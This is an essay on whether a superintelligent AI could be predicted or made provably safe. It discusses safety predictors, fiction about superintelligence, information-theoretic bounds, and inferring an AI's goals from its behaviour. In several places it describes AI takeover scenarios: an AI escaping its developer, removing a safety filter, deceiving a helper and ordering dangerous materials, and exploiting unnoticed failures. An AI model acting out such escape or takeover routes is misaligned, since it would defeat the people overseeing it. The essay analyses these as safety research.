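The cellular automaton Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row of cells into blocks of three and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. A block is then 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 three steps earlier. A run of such blocks therefore loses one from each end every three steps, so a run of 21 disappears after 33 steps. These changes can be calculated without tracking individual cells, but the calculation gives no information about the scattered 1s that never fill a block.

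Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, but rule 110 is, because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The only forecast Israeli and Goldenfeld found for rule 110 is that the pattern 01010 can never appear after the first step, because no arrangement of cells leads to it. They call this forecast trivial, but if 01010 were the only harmful pattern, it would rule out any harm after the first step. An irreducible process can therefore have a provable safety property.

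The search failed for 16 rules, and Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether they lacked computing power or had met a deeper obstacle. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argued that the chance of finding some simpler description approaches certainty as the scale grows. That description may not be useful, though. For example, someone might be able to forecast an AI-run factory's yearly output without knowing whether the factory will poison the river.

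### The self-prediction argument

Alfonseca and colleagues' proof leaves open whether people could predict one particular superintelligence. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, argued that they probably could not. They accept that safety doesn't require anyone to predict each action. People need only a safety predictor, a method of telling whether an agent's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes. Their argument is:

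1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If a sufficiently intelligent agent had a safety predictor, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that affect safety.
3. Therefore, no such agent can have a safety predictor.

The second premise rests on three claims: that a safety predictor would foresee the results of deliberations that affect safety, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that a safety predictor must be simpler than the agent.

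#### Can an agent foresee its own decision?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend the first premise by intuition. They hold that an agent has to weigh the reasons for and against an action to find out what it will decide. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd proved a related result, that predicting one's own decision is strictly harder than making it. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes a more precise version, that any general method for working out what a decider will decide within a given time must take longer than that time for some decisions.

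The word "some" allows exceptions. Suppose an AI compares a thousand plans after a filter has removed every plan that involves weapons. Before it starts comparing, it can't tell which plan it will choose, but it can be certain that the plan won't involve weapons. A safety predictor needs to know only properties like this one. The first premise is therefore plausible for the exact decision but false for some of its properties.

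Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that the filter is not part of the AI's deliberation. They consider it a "technological fantasy" to expect engineers to build fixed goals into AI systems that learn. A fixed filter might be just as hard to build, and the AI might find a way to remove it. These are serious engineering problems, but they don't make the idea of a safety predictor contradictory.

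#### Does the predictor have to be certain?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their argument applies only to predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner, so the first premise would be false if it were about probable predictions. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that provably safe AI seems impossible, and that their argument does not address AI that is probably safe.

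They still want any probabilistic method to have a provable margin of error, because the stakes are so high. Even a small error rate adds up over many decisions. If a predictor misses one dangerous decision in a thousand on average, and the errors are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one over a thousand such decisions.

Their other objection to such methods rests on the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take it to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as the system, so a controller for a superintelligence would be as dangerous as the superintelligence. The theorem requires less than that, because the best simple controller must respond consistently to the system's state but can respond the same way to many different states. For example, a thermostat controls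 a room's temperature without representing the furniture.

#### Could the agent use the predictor?

To run the safety predictor on itself, an agent would need the predictor and its inputs, such as the agent's own code. People could withhold both. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this an ad hoc answer, because they don't know how to build a flexible learner that can't learn one relatively simple thing. If the predictor were simple, a superintelligence might well rediscover it. It would have more trouble reproducing a forecast that depended on secret data, such as the results of tests it didn't know about.

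Even an agent that could use the predictor wouldn't have to contradict it. If it learned that it was certain to act safely, and had no wish to do otherwise, it could skip that part of its deliberation, just as someone who has given up smoking doesn't weigh the pros and cons of each cigarette. The contradiction is clearest for an agent that behaves like Scriven's avoider, and that agent also needs enough computing power to finish its computation.

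#### Must a safety predictor be simpler than the agent?

Much of the argument depends on this claim, and "simpler" could mean that the predictor has a shorter program, needs less computing time or is less intelligent.

A predictor need not be shorter than the program it predicts. The predictor in Legg's first proof is slightly longer and is right every time.

The predictor doesn't have to be faster than the agent either. Suppose it takes ten hours to predict a decision that the agent would reach in one. The predictor gives the agent no foresight, because the agent would know the decision sooner by deliberating. But people can run the predictor first and let the agent proceed only if the result is good. A predictor can therefore help people even when it doesn't help the agent, which breaks the link between the two premises. Lloyd's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that prediction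 takes longer than the decision. Predicting the decision takes ten times as much computing as making it, which might be acceptable for designing a new virus but not for answering an email.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a stronger argument about intelligence. If the predictor were as intelligent as the agent, people would need another predictor to check that it was safe, and so on without end. Computational sourcehood strengthens this worry. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) describes it as the idea that reproducing a process's behaviour requires something that preserves the structure of the process. If that were true of a superintelligence, a full simulation of it would be much like a second superintelligence. But a safety predictor doesn't have to reproduce all of the agent's behaviour, just as the forecast about 01010 doesn't reproduce rule 110.

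They also say that a "stupid but complex" predictor, one with more complexity than the agent but little intelligence, is purely hypothetical. Chess already has something similar in the tables that solve every position with seven or fewer pieces, which take up far more storage than Stockfish and involve no reasoning. Someone who follows them from a drawn position can be certain that Stockfish will not win. This works because the positions are few enough to list, and no one could make such a list for an open domain like politics.

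Without a list, the agent could still supply a proof that its plan has some safety property. People could check the proof with a short program that has no goals of its own, even if the proof were far longer than the plan and too complicated for any person to follow. But someone would first have to define harm precisely enough for a program to check. If the plan affects the world outside the computer, they would also need an accurate mathematical description of everything it could affect.

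## How much a story or a model can tell about a more capable agent

In the 1960s Vernor Vinge sent John W. Campbell, the editor of the science fiction magazine *Analog*, a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. Campbell turned it down with the note "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang quotes in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*.

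Campbell's magazine published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), about a chimpanzee whose intelligence has been amplified. Vinge could work out what the chimpanzee would do because it could be far cleverer than any other chimpanzee and still be no cleverer than he was. To write about an amplified human, he would have had to work out what someone cleverer than himself would do.

Vinge's law is that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. It applies Vinge's principle to fiction and generalises Campbell's complaint. The same limit applies to anyone who writes a realistic scenario about a superintelligence.

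Novelists have mostly avoided the problem. Chiang begins with J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which critics generally consider the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. Its hero, the boy Victor Stott, dies before he can do much. In two later stories, the geniuses die or degenerate before they can carry out their plans to conquer humanity. The hero of Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) acts for longer, but he and his fellow superhumans choose to die when the nations of the world turn against them.

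Vinge advised writers to keep superhumans offstage, or to portray them as children or in disguise. In a 2003 interview with the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he described two ways of keeping a distant future simple enough to write about. A huge disaster can send civilisation back to a lower level of technology, or the galaxy can have zones that limit how intelligent anything inside them can become, as in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. All these stories leave out what a superintelligence would do if nothing stopped it, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

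James Wallace Harris, writing on the blog Classics of Science Fiction in 2025, called Campbell's view "silly" because Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. Harris thinks people can describe superhuman abilities from the outside, just as biologists can study a dog's senses without knowing what it is like to be a dog. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, for example, an operation turns a man with a learning disability into a genius, and readers readily believe in the languages he learns and his academic success.

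Harris is right that an author can report a superhuman character's results. Keyes could write that his hero made a discovery without making it himself, just as an amateur can predict that Stockfish will win. But an author who wants to show the discovery has to supply it. Harris also expects superhumans to have only slightly better versions of existing human abilities, which makes them much easier to imagine than the minds Vinge meant. *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, an entry in an online notebook, suggests reading Campbell's note more simply, as meaning that Vinge could not sell him such a story.

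### How authors stretch the law

Yudkowsky lists three ways in which an author can make a character seem smarter than the author is:

- The author can plant what the character will need in earlier chapters. A crime writer decides who the murderer is and then puts mud on the murderer's boots, while the detective has to reason from the mud to the murderer.
- The author can choose only puzzles the character can solve. A real detective gets plenty of cases with no useful clue.
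- The author can decide that an idea works. If a character bluffs a guard, the guard believes it because the author says so. In real life, many ideas that seem excellent fail.

Yudkowsky thinks these devices let authors get somewhat more intelligence out of a character than they put in as work, but only somewhat.

The science fiction writer Larry Niven pointed out that an author can spend months on a puzzle that a character solves in seconds. If the author works on it for 500 hours and the character needs five seconds, the character thinks 360,000 times faster. A patient author can therefore give a fairly realistic picture of a mind that is only faster than a human one. Niven found it much harder to write characters whose thinking is better as well as faster, because extra months of work don't help an author who would never have had the character's ideas.

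Authors can also copy the choices of a more capable agent. A novelist who is bad at chess can give the heroine the moves from a game Stockfish played, and she will play better than the novelist could. But this requires a stronger agent to copy from, so it can't show what the first superintelligence would do.

A story can therefore mislead a forecaster in two opposite ways. The character's ideas are too ordinary because, by Vinge's law, they are limited to what the author could think of. The second and third devices make the character's plans too successful, since the author chose the obstacles and decided what would work. These errors don't cancel out, because a real superintelligence might fail at the clever trick in the story and succeed with one that no author has thought of.

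### Humanity as the superintelligence

Yudkowsky found another way around the law in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humanity is the superintelligence and its baffled makers are slower, less clever aliens.

The story is set in a world much like ours, except that the average IQ is 140. One day, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern that makes sense only when seen from Earth. People treat each change as one bit of a message. The bits seem to come in groups of 32, and the pattern starts to repeat roughly after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, so the message looks like a grid with 512 columns. It stops after 256 rows, for a total of 4,194,304 bits in about seven weeks.

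Scientists study this first grid for years and are left with two theories, that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second grid starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and rule out the other. More grids follow at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

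After thousands of years, people realise that the objects in the pictures are aliens trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that their universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer. They pretend to be stupid, learn the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and persuade someone there to mix some vials that arrive by post. The vials contain the first of several generations of tiny machines, which let people act at a reasonable speed in the aliens' world. By then half a billion years have passed for humanity and three days for the aliens, which gives people about 1,900 years to think for each alien second.

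The story works because readers don't have to imagine a mind better than their own. They know what scientists can do with a puzzle and plenty of time, and they can see that aliens who watched for three days would have missed nearly all of that work. The story is therefore a good illustration of a very fast mind, the kind Niven thought easier to depict, but a weaker guide to a mind that has better ideas.

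Yudkowsky wrote the story to answer people who say there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agrees that the limit exists. On average, one bit can rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. If each group of 32 bits usually differs from its neighbour in seven places, and any of the bits can change, each group adds at most about 24 bits of information. The first grid could still hold about 3 million bits, and Yudkowsky argues that scientists deduce far less from their data than the limit allows.

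He also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. It probably should, because near the Earth's surface the two theories differ by only about one part in a billion, and a webcam with 1,000 rows of pixels can measure the apple's position only to about one part in a thousand. A superintelligence could therefore invent general relativity without being able to tell from the video whether it was true.

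In Yudkowsky's story, the cleverest people on Earth worked for years without establishing which theory of the first grid was right, until 128 more bits settled the question in about two minutes. This supports Benthall's point that thinking can't replace data, although Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how far thinking can go.

The story's ending also illustrates Vinge's law. Once people reach the aliens' internet, their plan is to break into computers, design proteins, order materials from laboratories and deceive a helper. A well-read person in 2008 could have thought of every one of these steps, and Yudkowsky himself decided that each would work.

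### How much a description can convey

In information theory, a description of k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases, because it can take at most 2ᵏ forms. Suppose an agent has 32 equally likely actions, and someone who knows which it will take can send a forecaster only two bits. The forecaster can receive only four messages, so they can make at most four forecasts. At best, they will be right in four cases out of 32, or 12.5 per cent of the time.

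A few bits of information are enough to answer some questions about an agent but not others. A chess rating between 0 and 4,095 takes only 12 bits to write down. A club player who knows a grandmaster's rating can predict who will win their game, but not the grandmaster's next 40 moves. A simplified model of a superintelligence could be similarly useful if it captured what the agent wants and how capable it is.

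A description can also be very long and contain almost no information about its subject. The measure that matters is mutual information, which is how much the description reduces a reader's uncertainty:

I(action; description) = H(action) − H(action | description)

Here H(action) is the entropy of the action before reading the description, and H(action | description) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. A 300-page novel about a superintelligence contains millions of bits, but the novel has zero mutual information with the actual agent's next action if its author knew nothing about that agent.

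Rewriting the description doesn't help. The data-processing inequality says that if someone produces a new text from a description, without any other source of information about the agent, then

I(action; new text) ≤ I(action; description)

Software can make a blurred photograph of a car's number plate easier to read, but where the blur has completely removed digits, it can only fill in plausible ones. Similarly, an author who turns a one-page summary of an AI system into a novel may add dates, cities and conversations, but these come from the author's imagination. To add information about the system itself, the author would need something like the results of a new test.

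A shortage of information limits even the best possible forecaster. Suppose the 32 actions are equally likely, so the next one has an entropy of 5 bits, and a description supplies 2 of those bits. The reader is left with 3 bits of uncertainty and makes their best guess. Let e be the probability that this guess is wrong.

Now imagine that someone tells the reader whether the guess was right. This can remove at most 1 bit of uncertainty. If the guess was right, none is left. If it was wrong, the action is one of the other 31, which leaves slightly less than 5 bits at most. So the original 3 bits can't be more than 1 + 5e:

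3 ≤ 1 + 5e, and therefore e ≥ 0.4

This result is a form of Fano's inequality. It means that any forecaster with this description, even another superintelligence, will be wrong at least 40 per cent of the time.

Most descriptions with 2 bits of information are less helpful than that. If a description narrows the 32 actions to eight equally likely ones, the best guess is wrong seven times out of eight. A description that names a single action, is correct 59 per cent of the time and gives no hint about the other actions also supplies about 2 bits, but the best guess is then wrong only 41 per cent of the time. This second description takes 5 bits of text to supply those 2 bits of information, because it has to name one of 32 actions.

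### Information a reader can use

These limits apply even to readers with unlimited computing power, and real readers can do much worse. For example, a few hundred lines of code could determine every move a chess engine will ever make, by trying every possible continuation of a game and choosing a move that leads to the best result the engine can force. Someone with the code has complete information about the engine's moves, so Fano's inequality sets no minimum on their errors. But chess has far too many possible games for them ever to finish running the program, and the code alone would hardly help them guess a move.

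Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes account of this. They start with the set V of forecasting methods that a particular observer can use. For each question, they find the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve, and call it H_V. The usable information in a text is then

I_V(text → answer) = H_V(answer) − H_V(answer | text)

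If V contains every possible method, this is the same as mutual information.

Suppose an enemy has eight equally likely plans and sends an encrypted message that names one. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it and learn which plan it names, which is 3 bits of information. For an ordinary reader who sees only the encrypted text, the message has zero bits of usable information. If a computer decrypts it, the same reader gets all 3 bits. The computer has increased the usable information without receiving any new data about the enemy. Ordinary mutual information can't increase this way, by the data-processing inequality.

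Usable information can also depend on direction. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product can be extremely hard. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea of usable information to the internals of AI systems, where a network may hold the answer to a question in a form too tangled for a simple program to extract.

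Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, asked how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from a set of data. To show why older measures of information give a strange answer, they used AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing any human games, from rules and a training method that are both simple to describe. Because a short program determines the trained network, the network contains very little information by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity. Yet it plays better than any human and takes up megabytes, and someone with only the short program would need thousands of hours on specialised chips to produce it.

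Their measure, epiplexity, separates what an observer can learn from what will still look random. For each program P that can forecast the data within a time limit T, they add the length of the program to the average surprise that remains when the observer uses it:

total = |P| + average of log₂ 1/P(data)

They then take the program with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity, and the remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy. A million fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives heads and tails equal chances. That leaves a million bits of surprise. A million bits that simply alternate between 1 and 0 have very little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy.

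Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata with equally simple rules, each of which can be fully described in eight bits. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, whose patterns repeat. They made no progress on rule 30, which is deterministic but produces output they could not distinguish from random. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more computing power, because it produces a mixture of random-looking detail and patterns they could learn. How much a reader with limited computing power can get out of a rule therefore differs enormously, even among rules that are equally simple.

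The order of the data also affects how much a model learns from it. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on chess games in two formats, one giving the moves and then the final position, the other giving the final position first. The second format was harder to predict, because the model had to work out how the pieces could have reached their squares, but the models learned more structure from it. This difference disappeared when the models had little computing power.

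Working through a scenario can be useful even though, by the data-processing inequality, it adds no information about the agent. Readers have limited time, and an author can work out consequences of known facts that they would not have worked out themselves. *That Alien Message* does this when it converts a difference in speed into 1,900 years per second. But an author can't supply a fact that nobody has yet, and strong uncontainability depends on such facts.

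### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

A short text from a more capable agent can be very useful if its readers can check it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding these factors took him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the answer in an afternoon.

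In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude did something similar with the invariant subspace problem. If a machine stretches a flat sheet to twice its width without changing its height, every point on the horizontal line through the centre stays on that line, so the line is an invariant subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space has such a line if the coordinates can be complex numbers, and mathematicians use this to break transformations into simpler pieces.

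The problem asks whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. Specifically, it asks whether every bounded linear transformation of such a space leaves some smaller part of it invariant, apart from the single point at zero. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a transformation that leaves no such part invariant. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the paper is only five pages long.

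Finding those five pages by chance would have been hopeless. If they contain 15,000 characters from a set of 100 symbols, there are 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the same length. But Anthropic's researchers could read the argument, confirm it and improve its presentation, and a computer could check a formal version. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, rather than the broader class of spaces in which mathematicians had already found counterexamples.

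The paper could be so short because its readers already knew a great deal. In the formal version, the main theorems depend on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items. Someone without this background would be like the tenth-century guard with the blueprint of an air conditioner. So the length of a text is a poor guide to how much it can teach, because that also depends on what its readers already know.

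Some correct answers are beyond any human reader. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) describes Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The formal proof runs to 17.4 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. Six proof checkers accepted it, but nobody could explain why the hypothesis is true. People learned from the proof, with great confidence, that the hypothesis is true, but they learned very little about how Claude had reached that conclusion.

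A superintelligence could therefore give people short, reliable answers to some questions without becoming much more predictable. For example, someone who has checked all five pages of Claude's proof about invariant subspaces still can't predict what Claude will prove next.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People who can't check an answer may still be able to learn the ideas behind it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and to teach them to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

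The researchers looked for AlphaZero's ideas without a list of what those might be. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that explores possible continuations. The researchers found cases in which the search rated one line of play clearly above another, and compared the network's internal activity along the two lines. A pattern of activity that was consistently stronger along the higher-rated line might represent an idea that had led AlphaZero to rate it higher. They called such a pattern a concept.

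The researchers then used two tests to discard most of the candidate concepts. To test whether a concept was new, they compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games, using 17,184 positions. In two of the network's later layers, activity varied more on AlphaZero's games than on the human games, and the researchers kept concepts that relied on this extra variety. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed examples of it to another AI system that didn't know it, and kept the concept only if the examples helped that system improve on similar positions.

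The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that called for a concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves without any explanation in words, and then tried new positions that called for the same concept. In one example, White's queen and rooks are gathered around a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

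After the lesson, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. The study had only four players and compared each with their own earlier results, so practice or differences between the positions could explain some of the improvement. The study still shows that people can learn something from a stronger agent that they had not put into it.

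The lesson contained very little information. Identifying the best of 32 legal moves gives at most 5 bits on average, so the answers to a dozen positions come to about 60 bits, compared with megabytes in AlphaZero's network. This could still help the grandmasters because they had spent their lives studying chess. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. They suggest that people have habits about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero, which never learned from people, doesn't share them.

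The grandmasters could see the point of the moves once they had examples, so the concepts are closer to weak uncontainability than to the strong form. But the study was bound to find concepts like this, because the researchers had already discarded those that another AI system couldn't learn. So it gives no estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

Other studies suggest that human concepts are easier to find in some parts of a network than in others. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network, which was trained without any human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the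 centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on a concept present in half of the positions.

Chess is also unusually easy to teach. The rules are public, the students were the best in the world, and a strong program can confirm that a surprising move is good. If a superintelligence taught a diplomat an equally unfamiliar idea about negotiation, the diplomat would have no such way to tell a good lesson from a manipulative one.

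### What a scenario is evidence for

People have written detailed scenarios about how a superintelligence might arise and what it might do. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems could take over AI research, and offers two endings. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that built it and eventually causes human extinction.

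As a forecast of the exact course of events, any such scenario is weak. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11 per cent. Even if every step has a 95 per cent chance, the whole sequence has only a 60 per cent chance. A scenario with dozens of specific dates, companies and conversations is almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

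Readers tend to find a story more convincing when details are added, even though they can't make it more probable. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the probability of a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, and another estimated the probability of a break for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because a break for any reason includes a break together with an invasion.

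An outcome can be likely even when a particular route to it is unlikely, because a capable agent whose first attempt fails can try something else. Suppose that at each of the ten steps the agent has three independent methods, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, and can try them in turn. The chance that all three fail at a given step is 0.8 per cent. The agent then has about a 92 per cent chance of completing all ten steps, even though the chance that the first method works every time is still about 11 per cent.

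That higher figure assumes that the agent can fail without consequences. If people notice the first failed attempt and switch the agent off, it gets only one method per step and its chance falls back to 11 per cent. Much of the disagreement about such scenarios is about what would happen to the agent after a failure. Someone who expects early failures to bring a strong response will think each uncertain step makes the outcome much less likely, whereas gaps in the story will hardly matter to someone who expects failures to be invisible or harmless to the agent. The story can't settle the disagreement, because its author decides who notices what.

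A scenario is more useful against the claim that an AI could not possibly cause a catastrophe. One workable route refutes that claim, even if the agent is unlikely to take it. But every step of the route has to be possible. If experts think each of ten steps has a 5 per cent chance of being impossible, for example because a machine could never be built as described, there is only a 60 per cent chance that the whole route is possible. Readers of a scenario usually have to trust the author about the harder steps, whereas readers of Claude's five pages could check every step of its argument. Specialists can help by testing individual steps, such as whether a laboratory would fill a suspicious order.

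Comparing several scenarios can also help people choose precautions. Suppose eight out of ten plausible scenarios require a laboratory to make dangerous DNA. Checking orders for DNA would then be worthwhile even if no one knew which scenario was closest to the truth. But humans wrote all ten, and an agent that knew of another route could avoid the laboratory.

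## Inferring an agent's next behaviour from its past

People who distrust scenarios can observe the agent instead. A company can run an AI system on thousands of tasks before release and record what it does. The record helps predict what the system will do in new situations only if its past behaviour is a good guide.

Someone who knows a system's goal can predict some things about it without a record of its past behaviour. For example, nobody had to predict AlphaGo's next move to know that it would bring AlphaGo closer to winning. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also proposed the self-prediction argument, argue that someone first has to find out what the goal is. If "goal" only summarises what a system tends to do, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them, naming the goal adds nothing to the record. Engineers who had built a fixed goal into a system could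 use it to predict the system's behaviour, but today's most capable systems acquire whatever goals they have during training.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. When it is released with some red paint, it paints the ground, because it had learned to prefer red ground. A robot with that goal and a robot with the goal of finding the square would behave the same way in the labyrinth, so no record of its behaviour there could show which goal it had.

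They conclude that predicting AI systems is a more fundamental problem than giving them the right goals, because people can't tell whether a goal is right without predicting what the system will do. Goals are therefore not a shortcut to prediction, but inferring them may still be possible. For example, someone could test the robot by giving it a pot of paint in a locked room before releasing it. A forecaster who still can't infer the goal is left with instrumental convergence, which covers only the means that many goals share.

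### What observers can rule out

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out the most that anyone could infer from a record of an agent's behaviour, even if they could see how well each decision had served the agent's goal.

They assume that the AI acts as if it had a causal world model. This is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables and unobserved factors. To work out what would happen if a drug held a patient's blood pressure at a particular level, someone using the model replaces the rule for blood pressure with that value and leaves the other rules unchanged. The AI chooses the decision with the highest expected utility in its model, where utility is a score between 0 and 1. Its "beliefs" are just probabilities calculated from the model.

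An AI is grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision there. Grounding is a reasonable assumption for a system with a lot of practice in that environment. But the model could still be wrong about a new environment, and observers don't know what the model contains.

In a new situation, observers can rule out a decision by a grounded AI if some alternative would be better in every world model that fits the record. The AI is weakly predictable if they can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the decisions they can rule out include all the dangerous ones.

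### One record, two opposite treatments

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Low | No | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
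| 5 | Low | No | No |

Treatment 0 cures 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 cures 60 per cent, so a grounded AI that has tried both will prefer treatment 1.

Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure high. This changes nothing for types 1 and 4. But nobody has ever seen types 2, 3 and 5 with high blood pressure, so the AI could have either of these world models:

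- In model A, treatment 0 cures none of those three types when their blood pressure is high, and treatment 1 cures types 3 and 5.
- In model B, treatment 0 cures all three, and treatment 1 cures none.

Both models reproduce the training record exactly, but they recommend opposite treatments for patients on the second drug:

| | Training record | Second drug, model A | Second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
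| Recovery with treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery with treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Bellot and colleagues measure this uncertainty with the preference gap, which is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another in the AI's own model. With the second drug, treatment 1 is certain to cure types 1 and 4, so its recovery rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. Treatment 0 is certain to cure type 4 and to fail on type 1, so its rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Observers can't rule out either treatment, because each could be worse than the other.

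### The general condition

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the condition for an AI to be weakly predictable when an outside change fixes some variables at a value z. Let c be the information the AI has when it decides. For the training environment when the AI chooses d, let a_d be the probability of seeing both c and z, b_d the probability of not seeing z, and u_d the average utility in the cases with both c and z. The AI is weakly predictable if and only if, for some decision d* and some alternative d,

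a_d u_d / (a_d + b_d) − (a_d* u_d* + b_d*) / (a_d* + b_d*) > 0

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility that d could have in any model that fits the record, and the second is the highest that d* could have. Observers can rule out d* only if the worst case for some alternative d is better than the best case for d*.

If the AI knows nothing about a patient before deciding, both denominators equal 1. In the worst case, everyone who had low blood pressure in training then counts as a failure, and in the best case they all count as successes. For treatment 1 against treatment 0, this gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6), which is −0.4 again.

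The result depends heavily on how common the new situation was in training. If treatment 1 still cured everyone with high blood pressure and treatment 0 still cured half of them, but more than two thirds of all patients had high blood pressure, observers could rule out treatment 0. As the situation becomes rarer in training, the left side of the condition approaches −1, and the record places no limit on what the AI might prefer. Some of the situations that matter most for safety are like this. For example, nobody can observe how an AI uses a real opportunity to seize power until it has one.

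The limit comes from the record of past behaviour, so thinking harder would not remove it, just as thinking harder about a coin would not reveal which way it is biased. A superintelligence would face the same limit in predicting how people would behave in a situation new to them.

However, these are worst-case bounds, so they allow for every model that fits the record, even very strange ones. A doctor who knew enough about the disease to find model B very implausible could still make a good forecast, although the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

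### Weaker assumptions

Real AI systems will not satisfy all these assumptions, so Bellot and colleagues recalculated the bounds for several other cases:

| What observers assume | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI is only approximately grounded | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
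| The AI moves to patients who mostly have high blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

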